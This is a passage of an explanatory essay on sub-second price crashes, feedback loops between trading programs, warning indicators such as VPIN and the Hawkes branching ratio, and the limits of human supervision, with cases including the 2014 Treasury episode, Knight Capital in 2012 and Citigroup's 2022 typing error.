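Johnson and colleagues searched for very fast crashes and spikes in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash if a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or more than ten per trading day. Very short ones were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

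Over longer periods, the sizes of large price moves tend to follow a power law, a pattern in which moves of twice the size are always rarer by the same factor. The crashes and spikes that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well. As the researchers included shorter events, the fit broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

Since 650 milliseconds is also the grandmaster's recognition time, they concluded that the market changes character at about the speed of human thought. People and machines trade together above this threshold, but below it is an "all-machine phase" in which only programs can affect the price. They suggested that the threshold is lower for crashes because most investors own shares and react to a fall as quickly as they can. The journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao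 and colleagues, 2013), kept the claim of an abrupt transition.

One explanation for sudden price jumps is crowding, in which many traders use the same strategy. In one model, traders look at the last few price moves and follow whichever of their strategies has worked best recently. If a trader remembers m moves, there are 2^(m+1) possible strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small, and many of them use the same one of the few strategies available. If that strategy is to sell after several falls in a row, each fall leads to another in a runaway interaction. With this crowding, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. When there are more strategies than traders, the swings grow only with the square root of that number, because the traders' actions partly cancel out.

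The events are real, but the evidence for the transition is indirect. The data contained prices but not traders' identities, so nobody observed people dropping out below 650 milliseconds. The comparison with the grandmaster is also inexact, because 650 milliseconds is the time she needs to recognise the danger, before she moves a piece. A trader with the same reflexes would also need time to decide and click. Johnson and colleagues said that ruling out other explanations might require data on who was trading.

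### One order can look like a loop

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, used the same definition but reached a different conclusion. They studied 5,140 events from four very volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds, moved the price by 2.45 per cent and consisted of about 19 trades, all on one exchange. They attributed most of the events to a particular kind of order and to the division of the American share market among many exchanges.

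American rules generally prevent an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but they protect only the best price at each exchange, not the orders behind it. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order to declare that they have already dealt with the best prices at other exchanges. The exchange can then fill the order immediately from its own book, however far the price moves within the trader's limit.

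Suppose exchanges A and B both have buy orders for 200 shares at 99.99. Behind these, B has buyers for another 5,000 shares at 99.98, while A has only a few small orders at prices down to 98. A trader who wants to sell 5,000 shares sends 200 to B and a sweep order for 4,800 to A. The order on A drives the price towards 98, even though B had plenty of buyers at 99.98. Someone watching only A's prices would see a sudden crash of up to 2 per cent, probably with a quick recovery.

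This pattern fitted 68 per cent of the events. Another 5 per cent came from ordinary orders that an exchange had partly passed on to other exchanges before filling the rest itself, and the remainder fitted neither pattern. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89 in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of which carried the sweep label.

Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, argue that interactions between trading programs must cause the jumps in which a price falls and immediately recovers, because news can't explain them. Two opposite announcements would have to arrive almost together. That is a good argument against news, but a large order in a thin order book produces the same pattern without any news or any reaction from other programs, and a single order is not a runaway interaction.

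Golub and colleagues still thought high-frequency traders had probably sent the sweep orders, because the events were so fast and most investors can't send such orders directly. The public data don't identify senders, so several programs acting at once could look like a single sender. In 38 per cent of the events, the best displayed orders disappeared before anyone traded against them. Their owners had apparently canceled them, so in these cases, at least, other programs may well have been reacting.

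More recent data point to thin order books. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* covers 100 heavily traded American stocks in each of two years and records 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Often, a single jump in the best available price was nearly large enough to meet the 0.8 per cent threshold. The largest jumps tended to come with little trading, and the gap between the best buy and sell prices had usually begun to widen before the event. The researchers conclude that canceled orders had left some price levels in the book empty, and that an incoming order then moved the price across them. Cancellations by people, as well as by programs, could have this effect.

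A feedback loop should produce a series of growing moves, but many of these events had one dominant jump. Loops could still have contributed, because thin order books also raise the loop gain, and a market maker's program may cancel its orders because others have. The researchers favour explaining the events by liquidity rather than by programs' reactions, but accept that there may be other mechanisms. The 18,520 events therefore show that prices can move too fast for people to react, but they are poor evidence of how often programs drive each other out of control.

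### Markets with people and programs in a laboratory

Researchers can rarely tell from real market data which traders are people and which are programs, but in a laboratory they can decide this themselves. Soon after Johnson and colleagues released their paper, the British government's Foresight project commissioned an experiment to test their claim. Cartlidge and Cliff describe the results in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*.

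Each market had six students and six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Every student had a counterpart program with identical orders to fill. The researchers paid the students £25 each and gave iPads to the two who made the most profit. Across 24 ten-minute rounds, they varied how long the programs paused between actions, from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. They later excluded one round because a student's screen had crashed.

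If students and programs mixed freely, about half of all trades would be between two students or between two programs. A higher share would mean that the market was splitting into a human part and a machine part:

| Time programs slept between actions | Trades within the same group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% |
| 1 second | 54.2% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% |
| 10 seconds | 47.5% |

The share was significantly above half only for the fastest programs. The researchers took this as tentative support for Johnson and colleagues, but the share rose gradually, with no sudden change at the speed of human thought. Even with the fastest programs, over 40 per cent of trades were between a student and a program, so the market was still far from all-machine.

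The experiment also has serious limits. Any new order or trade woke the programs early, so the supposedly slow ones could sometimes act quickly. Because each participant could only buy or only sell, within fixed price limits, the market could not produce a sudden crash. Cartlidge and Cliff therefore tested whether fast programs trade more with each other, but not whether this causes price jumps.

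Another laboratory market more closely resembled human supervision. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, participants could launch, halt and replace trading programs at will while also trading by hand. Flash crashes and sudden price surges occurred in the early periods, but not in the sessions where people traded only by hand. Being able to halt the programs was not enough to prevent these price swings. Since they happened early, inexperience may have mattered as much as reaction time.

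### How long real episodes last

Known episodes vary far too much in duration for the argument from speed to hold generally, since it assumes that the harm is over before a person can act. Of the episodes in the table, Golub and colleagues report the times for Goldman Sachs and BATS, and Cartlidge and Cliff mention the fall in the pound, which happened while they were writing.

| Episode | Duration | What happened |
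|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs shares, 2008 | Under 0.4 seconds | The price fell by 1.6% and came straight back |
| First trading of BATS, an exchange operator, 2012 | 1.5 seconds | The price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 |
| British pound, 2016 | 2 minutes | The pound fell by 6%, then recovered most of the loss |
| US Treasury market, 2014 | 12 minutes | The ten-year yield fell sharply and rebounded |
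| Flash Crash, 2010 | 36 minutes | Share prices collapsed and recovered |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | One firm lost about $460 million |
| Amazon booksellers, 2011 | Weeks | A textbook reached $23.7 million |

This list overrepresents long and costly episodes because they attract more attention. Sub-second jumps far outnumber the rest, but most probably cost little. Even if the sellers in the Goldman Sachs case had sold all 86,000 shares at the lowest price, they would have received about $163,000 less than at the starting price. A loss of that size would matter to the sellers, but it wouldn't threaten the market.

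No supervisor, however fast, can stop a jump like this. If a single order causes it, the best chance to catch that order is before it leaves the firm, with an automatic limit on how far from the market price it may trade. People can still deal with what follows. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buy and sell prices across exchanges more than doubled after a jump, and that the effect lasted at least a minute.

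The jumps also tend to come in clusters. On 28 January 2021, when speculators were rushing to buy certain shares, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* reports 444 jumps in American Airlines stock alone, an average of one every 53 seconds over a normal trading day. A supervisor could do nothing about the first jump but had plenty of time to withdraw a program before the last.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

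In the longer episodes, a person could easily have pressed a button in time. Knowing whether to press it was much harder, as one morning in the US government debt market showed.

Treasury securities are bonds that the US government sells to borrow money. Traders usually follow their yield, the annual return to someone who buys at the current price. The yield falls when the price rises. The Treasury market is one of the deepest in the world and was worth $12.7 trillion at the time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015). Computers had come to do much of the trading between large firms. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and mostly use fast automated strategies, accounted for more than half the volume, and banks for most of the rest.

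On 15 October 2014, investors were already nervous about the European economy. Many had bet on rising interest rates and had spent the previous weeks closing those bets by buying Treasuries. At 8:30 a.m. in New York, the government published retail sales figures that were slightly worse than expected. Yields fell more than such a small surprise would normally explain. Order books then became much thinner over the next hour, according to a joint staff report by the U.S. Treasury and four other agencies (2015).

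At 9:33, with no further news, the yield on the ten-year bond began to drop. By 9:39, it had fallen by 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to a price rise of roughly 1.4 per cent. By 9:45, it had regained nearly all of that. Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues report in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15* that trading volume during these twelve minutes was 6 to 10 times the average. The yield's range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Since 1998, its daily range had been wider only three times, each time after a major policy announcement.

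Agency staff had records of individual trades, including who made them. Large trades had taken place earlier that morning, but none seemed to have caused the jump, and no group of traders built up or sold off a large position during it. Principal trading firms bought heavily while prices rose and sold heavily while they fell. As a group, they also continued to offer trades to others, keeping their buy and sell prices close together but for smaller amounts. Banks widened the gap between their buy and sell prices and for a time offered almost nothing for sale.

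Much of this resembles a runaway interaction. The order book was thin, so each purchase moved the price further, and the large volume with little change in anyone's position recalls the hot-potato trading of 2010. But fast trading in both directions can also be a response to a price move with another cause. Just before 9:33, a surge of canceled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers, and during the jump, firms traded with themselves more often than usual, taking both sides of the same transaction. The U.S. Treasury and its partners could not tell whether the slowdown or the self-trading had contributed, and they found no single cause.

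The price reversed by itself, and neither a person nor a circuit breaker appears to have ended the episode. The platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. The futures exchange did, but trading continued throughout.

In twelve minutes, a supervisor who took ten seconds per response could have responded 72 times. But at 9:36, a supervisor at a trading firm would have seen a rapidly rising price, enormous volume and no news. The cause could have been an announcement that others had heard first, a fault in the firm's own program, a large investor in a hurry, or a loop between trading programs. The right response depended on the cause. A faulty program should stop at once, but stopping a sound one would have removed more orders from an order book that already had too few.

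The joint report came out nine months later, and its findings were still preliminary, even though staff from five agencies had studied records that no supervisor could have seen that morning. A supervisor who took only six minutes to conclude that a loop was driving prices up would have stopped the firm's program when the price was already reversing.

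## Warning signals, false alarms and the limits of what one supervisor can see

Supervisors usually don't know which other programs are trading or why, so they have to infer a runaway interaction from the numbers on their screens. Most of these numbers also change for ordinary reasons.

### What the screens measure

A firm can measure the behaviour of its own programs exactly. For the rest of the market, it relies mainly on the data that exchanges publish, which show prices and quantities but not names. The table lists the most useful measures of both kinds:

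| Where | Measure | Warning sign | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Message rate | Far more orders, changes and cancellations than usual | Two programs that keep adjusting their quotes to each other |
| Firm | Fills (completed trades) against expectation | Orders on one side fill much faster than planned | An execution algorithm that speeds up with volume, or a market maker facing a wave of sellers |
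| Firm | Position drift | The position keeps moving away from its target | A market maker close to the limit at which it withdraws |
| Firm | Loss rate | Each minute's loss is larger than the last | Any loop that costs the firm money |
| Firm | Trades with oneself | The firm is both buyer and seller | A loop between two of the firm's own programs |
| Market | Depth | Few orders remain near the current price | Market makers withdrawing together |
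| Market | Spread | The gap between the best buy and sell prices widens | Market makers reacting to volatility |
| Market | Order imbalance | Nearly all the pressure comes from one side | Stop-loss and margin selling |
| Market | Price speed | The price moves unusually far within seconds or minutes | Any loop that moves prices, including one that arbitrage has brought in from another market |

No single measure detects every loop. When the two firms at CME kept enlarging their quotes in 2019, the loop showed up in the message rate, but the price never ran away, so a supervisor who watched only prices and losses would have missed it. Losses and price speed also tend to reveal a loop only after the harm has begun. Depth and spread can change earlier. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, for example, the spread had usually begun to widen before the price jumped.

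The way a program measures volatility can even help create a feedback loop. *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies* (Zigrand, Shin and Beunza, 2011), a review for the British government, describes a market maker's program that widens its spread when volatility rises. Suppose the program offers to buy at 99.99 and sell at 100.01. As sellers and buyers alternate, the last traded price moves back and forth by two cents. If the program widens its quotes to 99.97 and 100.03, the price moves by six cents. A program that measures volatility from traded prices will then register an increase and widen its quotes again. The midpoint between the quotes stays at 100.00 throughout, so a supervisor can spot the loop by comparing the midpoint with the last traded price.

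In a related loop, volatility leads traders to spread their orders over a wider range of prices, which leaves fewer orders near the current price. The next large order then moves the price further, adding to the volatility. This loop also moves the midpoint, so the supervisor would have to watch depth instead.

### VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading

The best-known attempt to turn such data into a single warning is VPIN, short for Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) uses it to estimate the "toxicity" of orders, meaning how likely market makers are to lose money to better-informed traders. If nearly everyone is selling, market makers keep buying an asset that is losing value, and they may eventually leave the market.

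The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, V, each holding one-fiftieth of an average day's trading. For the E-mini, the S&P 500 future at the centre of the 2010 crash, this was about 40,000 contracts.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, and the public data don't always show which of them initiated it. Easley and colleagues therefore split each minute's volume according to the price change. If the price didn't change, they count half as buying. If it rose by one standard deviation (a typical one-minute move), they count 84 per cent as buying.
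3. Take the difference between buying and selling in each bucket, ignoring its sign, and average it over the last 50 buckets.

As a formula, with V_S for selling and V_B for buying in each bucket:

VPIN = (sum of |V_S − V_B| over 50 buckets) / (50 × V)

The result is 0 if trading is perfectly balanced and 1 if it is entirely one-sided. The usual level depends on choices such as the length of the time intervals, so Easley and colleagues use a reading's percentile, the share of all readings that are lower.

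Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) wrote in the abstract of their first paper on the Flash Crash, *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, that VPIN captured rising toxicity in the hours and days before the collapse. Their published article, as quoted by Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, reported that VPIN was in its top 10 per cent by 11:55 a.m. New York time, in its top 5 per cent by 1:08 p.m., and at its highest level in the E-mini's history at 2:30 p.m. The mutual fund began its large sale two minutes later. Easley and colleagues suggested that market makers could use VPIN to manage their risk and that regulators could use it to slow or halt trading before a crash. They disclosed that they had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in it.

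Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from the exchange's full sequence of trades. They confirmed that it rose throughout the day, but found that it set its record after the crash, not before. VPIN had exceeded its 2:30 level on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. For the newer version of VPIN, which uses the volume split described above, the count was 49 days.

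They also argued that VPIN rises with trading volume even when orders are no more one-sided than before. Suppose 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute while the price falls by one standard deviation. The formula counts about 33,650 as selling and 6,350 as buying, so the imbalance is 68 per cent of the bucket. In a quieter market, the same volume might take two minutes to trade, split evenly between a minute in which the price falls and one in which it recovers. The two imbalances then cancel out, and the bucket counts as balanced. A busy market fills each bucket in fewer minutes, so imbalances have less chance to cancel out.

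The newer version of VPIN also infers selling from a falling price, so any large price move will look one-sided. Because volatile hours tend to follow volatile hours, VPIN will predict volatility to some extent, but so will volume or recent volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN added no predictive power once they controlled for these. When they classified trades one by one, which they consider more accurate, the main results reversed.

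Easley and colleagues had already rejected trade-by-trade classification as unreliable in fast markets. With that method, VPIN fell to unusually low levels right after the crash, while the market was rising by more than 4 per cent. Low VPIN implies balanced trading, which they thought very unlikely during such a rise. In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) accused their critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate" and said that independent research supported VPIN. They also argued that isolated higher readings in the past were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash.

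Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this too. In their calculations, the original version stood at its 95th percentile an hour before the crash and was still slightly below its 99th when the crash began. The newer version rose from its 79th percentile to its 95th over the same hour. They added that the supposedly independent research came from a laboratory López de Prado was affiliated with.

The critics have the better case. VPIN was high that afternoon, but an observer without hindsight would have seen similar readings on many days when nothing happened. Other warnings were at least as clear. At 2 p.m. the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, was already near its 99th percentile relative to its recent average, while the newer VPIN was at about its 80th.

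### The branching ratio

Another approach is to estimate how many further price changes each price change sets off. This comes closer to measuring a loop directly. The usual tool is a Hawkes model, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the model's expected rate of events at time t, and μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier events, and h describes how much an event at time tᵢ still raises the rate at time t. The area under h is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of events that one event directly sets off.

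The branching ratio, n, is much like the loop gain, except that in its simple form it counts price changes regardless of size or direction. If n is below 1, each outside event leads to an average of 1 / (1 − n) events, counting itself, and a share n of all events are reactions to earlier ones.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to changes in the midpoint of the E-mini's best buy and sell prices. They split data from 1998 to 2010 into windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that the influence of each event fades exponentially. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onward. They linked the increase to the growth of algorithmic trading.

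During the Flash Crash, the estimated branching ratio rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. At 0.72, each outside event produces about 3.6 events in total, including itself, and at 0.95 it produces 20. Nine days earlier, the market had fallen by a similar amount after a cut to Greece's credit rating, but the ratio had stayed normal. By 2:30 p.m. on the day of the crash, the trading rate had risen no faster than on the earlier day, but the branching ratio was already above its 95th percentile.

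A supervisor needs exactly this distinction between a market that is reacting to news and one that is reacting to its own trading. But two days are a very small test, and one reading in twenty is above the 95th percentile by definition.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a branching ratio of about 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. Their model let an event's influence fade much more slowly, so that it could still set off others days later. In their view, Filimonov and Sornette's short windows had missed these slow reactions. As programs became faster, more reactions fell inside a 30-minute window, so the estimate rose even though the true ratio had not changed.

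To test this, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data in which the ratio was always 1 and only the speed of reactions increased. Filimonov and Sornette's method estimated a ratio below 1 that rose steadily over the years, much like their published results. Hardiman and colleagues agreed that short-term reactions had increased, but reserved judgement on whether the method could warn of a crash. But if the full ratio is always close to 1, its level can't distinguish a dangerous market from a calm one.

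Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the longer periods had created a different error. Over two months, the market has calm and busy spells, and the model can wrongly attribute these changes in activity to events setting off other events. They showed that a mixture of unrelated events can produce an estimate near 1 when the true ratio is 0.

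A formula from Hardiman and colleagues' paper helps to show why. In a Hawkes model, the variance of the number of events in a long window, divided by the average number, is 1 / (1 − n)², where n is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. Suppose half the windows contain about 100 unrelated events each and the other half about 300, because there was more news. The average is 200 and the variance is about 10,200, or 51 times the average, so the formula gives an n of about 0.86, even though no event triggered another.

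According to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud later proposed a simple estimate that assumes no particular shape for h. The estimate works only for a single stream of events and has no simple extension to several, so it can't be used for loops that run between markets.

Even a perfect estimate would leave a supervisor with two problems. A high ratio can come from programs reacting to each other, but also from one investor splitting a large order into many small ones, as Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge. The ratio also takes time to measure, and their shortest window was ten minutes, while the fall in the E-mini on 6 May lasted about thirteen. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, but the midpoint changed up to 194 times a second during the crash. They spread those changes randomly within each second, which erased any pattern of faster reactions.

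### Twenty false alarms a day

Suppose an automatic system checks 500 stocks once a minute throughout the 390-minute American trading day, making 195,000 checks. If one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, there are about 20 false alarms a day, or about 410 in a month of 21 trading days. If the system also catches one real runaway interaction that month, only one alarm in 411 is real. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

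To bring false alarms down to one a month, the system could make only one error in about 4.1 million checks. Requiring two different warning signs at once may not be enough, because the signs are far from independent. Volume, volatility, spreads and VPIN often rise together, so a busy but harmless morning can set off several alarms at once. If two signs were independent and each had a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, they would coincide by chance only about once every two years.

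The system could instead wait until a warning has lasted for three minutes. That would filter out many brief disturbances, but if the harm doubles every minute, it will be eight times as large by the time the alarm goes off.

VPIN has the same problem, even though it covers only one contract. At about 50 readings a day, the 99th percentile sounds rarer than it is. Andersen and Bondarenko counted the days on which the newer version crossed each threshold at least once. Their percentages give the following numbers for a year of 252 trading days:

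| Threshold | Share of days with an alarm | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 16.2% | 41 |
| 95th percentile | 8.4% | 21 |
| 99th percentile | 3.1% | 8 |

According to Andersen and Bondarenko, Easley and colleagues once gave the example of a rule to halt the market temporarily whenever VPIN passed its 90th percentile. On these figures, the rule would have stopped trading on about 41 days a year. A market maker could reasonably use the same signal to trade a little more cautiously, since a false alarm would then cost very little.

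Real events are also too rare to show where the threshold should be. A designer can easily find a threshold that would have caught the 2010 crash, but has few other crashes to test it on.

### Normal from inside every firm

Better alarms within each firm would still miss some loops. Suppose 20 firms run similar programs that sell when the price falls, and each adds 0.06 to the loop gain. Their combined gain is 1.2, so after five rounds each firm is selling about 2.5 times as much per round as at the start. Each firm's own screen shows its program selling faster because the price is falling faster, as intended, and its position moving towards its target.

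The firms don't even need to have similar programs. Zigrand and colleagues describe a model with value-at-risk limits, which cap the loss a trader could plausibly suffer and tighten as volatility rises. A fall in prices first forces the traders who have taken the most risk to sell. Their sales lower prices further and increase volatility, which pushes more cautious traders to their limits too. Traders who had little in common beforehand end up selling the same assets. To each firm's risk staff, the limit appears to be working as intended.

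Such a dependence can remain almost invisible until it is strong enough to matter. Zigrand and colleagues compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened because pedestrians were unintentionally reinforcing each other's steps. Below an estimated threshold of 156 people, their steps largely cancelled out.

Supervisors can also become part of the feedback loop. If they respond to an alarm by overruling their programs and selling everything, they lower the price for other firms, whose supervisors may then do the same. But people sometimes recognise a loop that a program can't. Zigrand and colleagues think this may have happened in the crash of October 1987, when many investors seem to have turned off their automatic selling programs by the afternoon of the second day.

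An exchange is better placed than a single firm to see a loop between firms, but only on its own market. Surveillance was also not always live. *Raging Against the Algo Machines* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that new European guidelines called for real-time monitoring without clearly defining it, and that some firms considered next-day monitoring close enough. Alerts now come much faster, but explaining an episode that spans several markets can still take months, as it did for the Treasury market in 2014.

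### Registers and shared data

Chiodo and Müller propose a public or official register of important algorithms, recording what each one does, who controls it and where it operates. Since companies would object to revealing trade secrets, the register might cover only the largest or riskiest systems and describe their behaviour in general terms. They also suggest licensing the people or companies that develop or deploy algorithms. A licence would require a test beforehand and could be revoked if an algorithm caused harm.

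Their case for a partial register rests on the number of possible pairs. N programs form (N² − N) / 2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of programs. If a register made 10 per cent of the "invisible" programs visible, the number of pairs in which both programs are invisible would fall by 19 per cent. Registering 70 per cent would cut it by 91 per cent.

Counting a pair of programs as dealt with when only one is registered overstates what a supervisor could see. A supervisor generally needs to know about both programs to predict how they will interact. If 10 per cent of programs are registered, both programs are registered in only 1 per cent of pairs. If 70 per cent are registered, the figure is 49 per cent. A loop among 20 programs would be harder still to predict.

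A register would describe the programs but not the liquidity in the order book, which affects the loop gain just as much. A size threshold could also leave out individuals such as Navinder Singh Sarao, the spoofer in the 2010 case. In an emergency, an exchange or regulator would probably use the register mainly to find out which programs might be involved and whom to call.

Live data from all markets would let a supervisor add up a firm's positions across exchanges and follow a wave of selling from one market to another. After the Knight Capital failure in 2012, David Leinweber of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Flanagan that supercomputers could free regulators from limits on data size and speed. But supervisors would also need to know what to look for. Investigators overlooked the spoofing in the Flash Crash data, for example.

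If everyone can see the same warning, they may all react to it. Easley and colleagues hoped that VPIN would help market makers control their risk and stay in the market. Some might instead program their systems to withdraw at a certain reading, and if enough of them chose the same reading, their withdrawal would cause the loss of liquidity that VPIN was meant to predict. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the indicator private, but then each firm in the loop would still see only its own part of it.

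## Attention, diagnosis and the authority to stop

A supervisor with the right warning on screen can still act late, or act quickly and make things worse. Knight Capital's staff did both in 2012, and Citigroup's staff overlooked hundreds of warnings in 2022. Much of what went wrong resembles problems psychologists had already described in industrial plants and aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

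Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The paper discusses control rooms in process industries such as chemical production, where designers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to automate their jobs. The designers could only automate tasks that somebody knew how to specify, so the operator was left to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

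One reason is lack of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the last correction. A trader who takes over from a program in a falling market has the same difficulty, because the trader's own sales may cause the next drop in price.

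Operators who only watch also lose track of what the process is doing. According to Bainbridge, people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly must either decide without that knowledge or spend time acquiring it.

If a firm uses a trading program because it processes more information than a person can, and faster, nobody can check the program's decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

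Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, applied these points to high-frequency trading. Traders now mainly set up programs and watch them, so they tend to step in only when something unusual has happened. They may then have to work out what to do from first principles. In markets, unlike in chemical plants, competitors' programs will also try to profit from the fault while the staff are still thinking.

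### Vigilance and trust

People are bad at watching for things that almost never happen. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, writes that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. In Mackworth's best-known test, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a plain dial in regular steps, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed a larger share of the double steps after the first half-hour than during it.

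An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, so it may not hold for a trading desk just after the market opens. A supervisor there is more likely to miss a warning because it is one of many, especially if most earlier warnings were false alarms.

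Air traffic control deals with fatigue by limiting how long a controller may watch a sector of airspace. Baxter and Cartlidge think trading firms could do the same, but concede that even a well-rested supervisor can't follow trades that happen faster than anyone can read.

Operators also tend to trust a system too much when it has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge wrote that they will not monitor such a system effectively, although she cited no measurements of this. Too little trust also causes problems. In a 1980 study by Ephrath that she describes, a computer's help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

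In the first round of Cartlidge and Cliff's laboratory market experiments with human traders and programs, a bug made the programs trade at prices far from the normal level. According to Baxter and Cartlidge, nobody spotted the bug at the time, even though the market was quite simple, and the researchers found it only through extensive analysis afterwards. This was not a fair test of supervision, because the human participants were there to trade rather than to look for faults, but a real desk supervisor often has other work too.

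### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2011, Knight traded more American shares than any other securities firm. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how forgotten code caused its downfall.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for the router so that it could join a New York Stock Exchange service due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

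Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. If switched on after that, Power Peg would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

In the days before the launch, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

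At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Staff could have used them to find the fault before it did any damage, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

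Once the market opened, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It ultimately lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute of the fault, although it realised the loss later.

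As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed it in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued.

The main risk screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

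Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the cause while the router kept trading. At one point, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse, although undoing the latest change is a natural thing to try when a system fails on the first day of a new release.

The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the staff had disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards, their wrong diagnosis would have done little harm. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

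This was one firm's fault, not a runaway interaction, but it did move the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

The Knight case is still relevant to runaway interactions because the fault was hard to diagnose. Knight's staff had full access to the faulty program but misunderstood it while it was losing the firm large sums. In a runaway interaction, part of the cause lies in other firms' programs, which the staff can't inspect. The data company Nanex tried to diagnose Knight's problem from outside, using trading data accurate to the millisecond, and concluded that Knight had released a testing program by mistake. Baxter and Cartlidge still considered this the best explanation in 2013, a few months before the SEC published a different one.

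### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The trouble at Citigroup began with a typing error. Two British regulators investigated, and this account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The order system had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

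The trader checked the size, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed that was down. The system therefore substituted a price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

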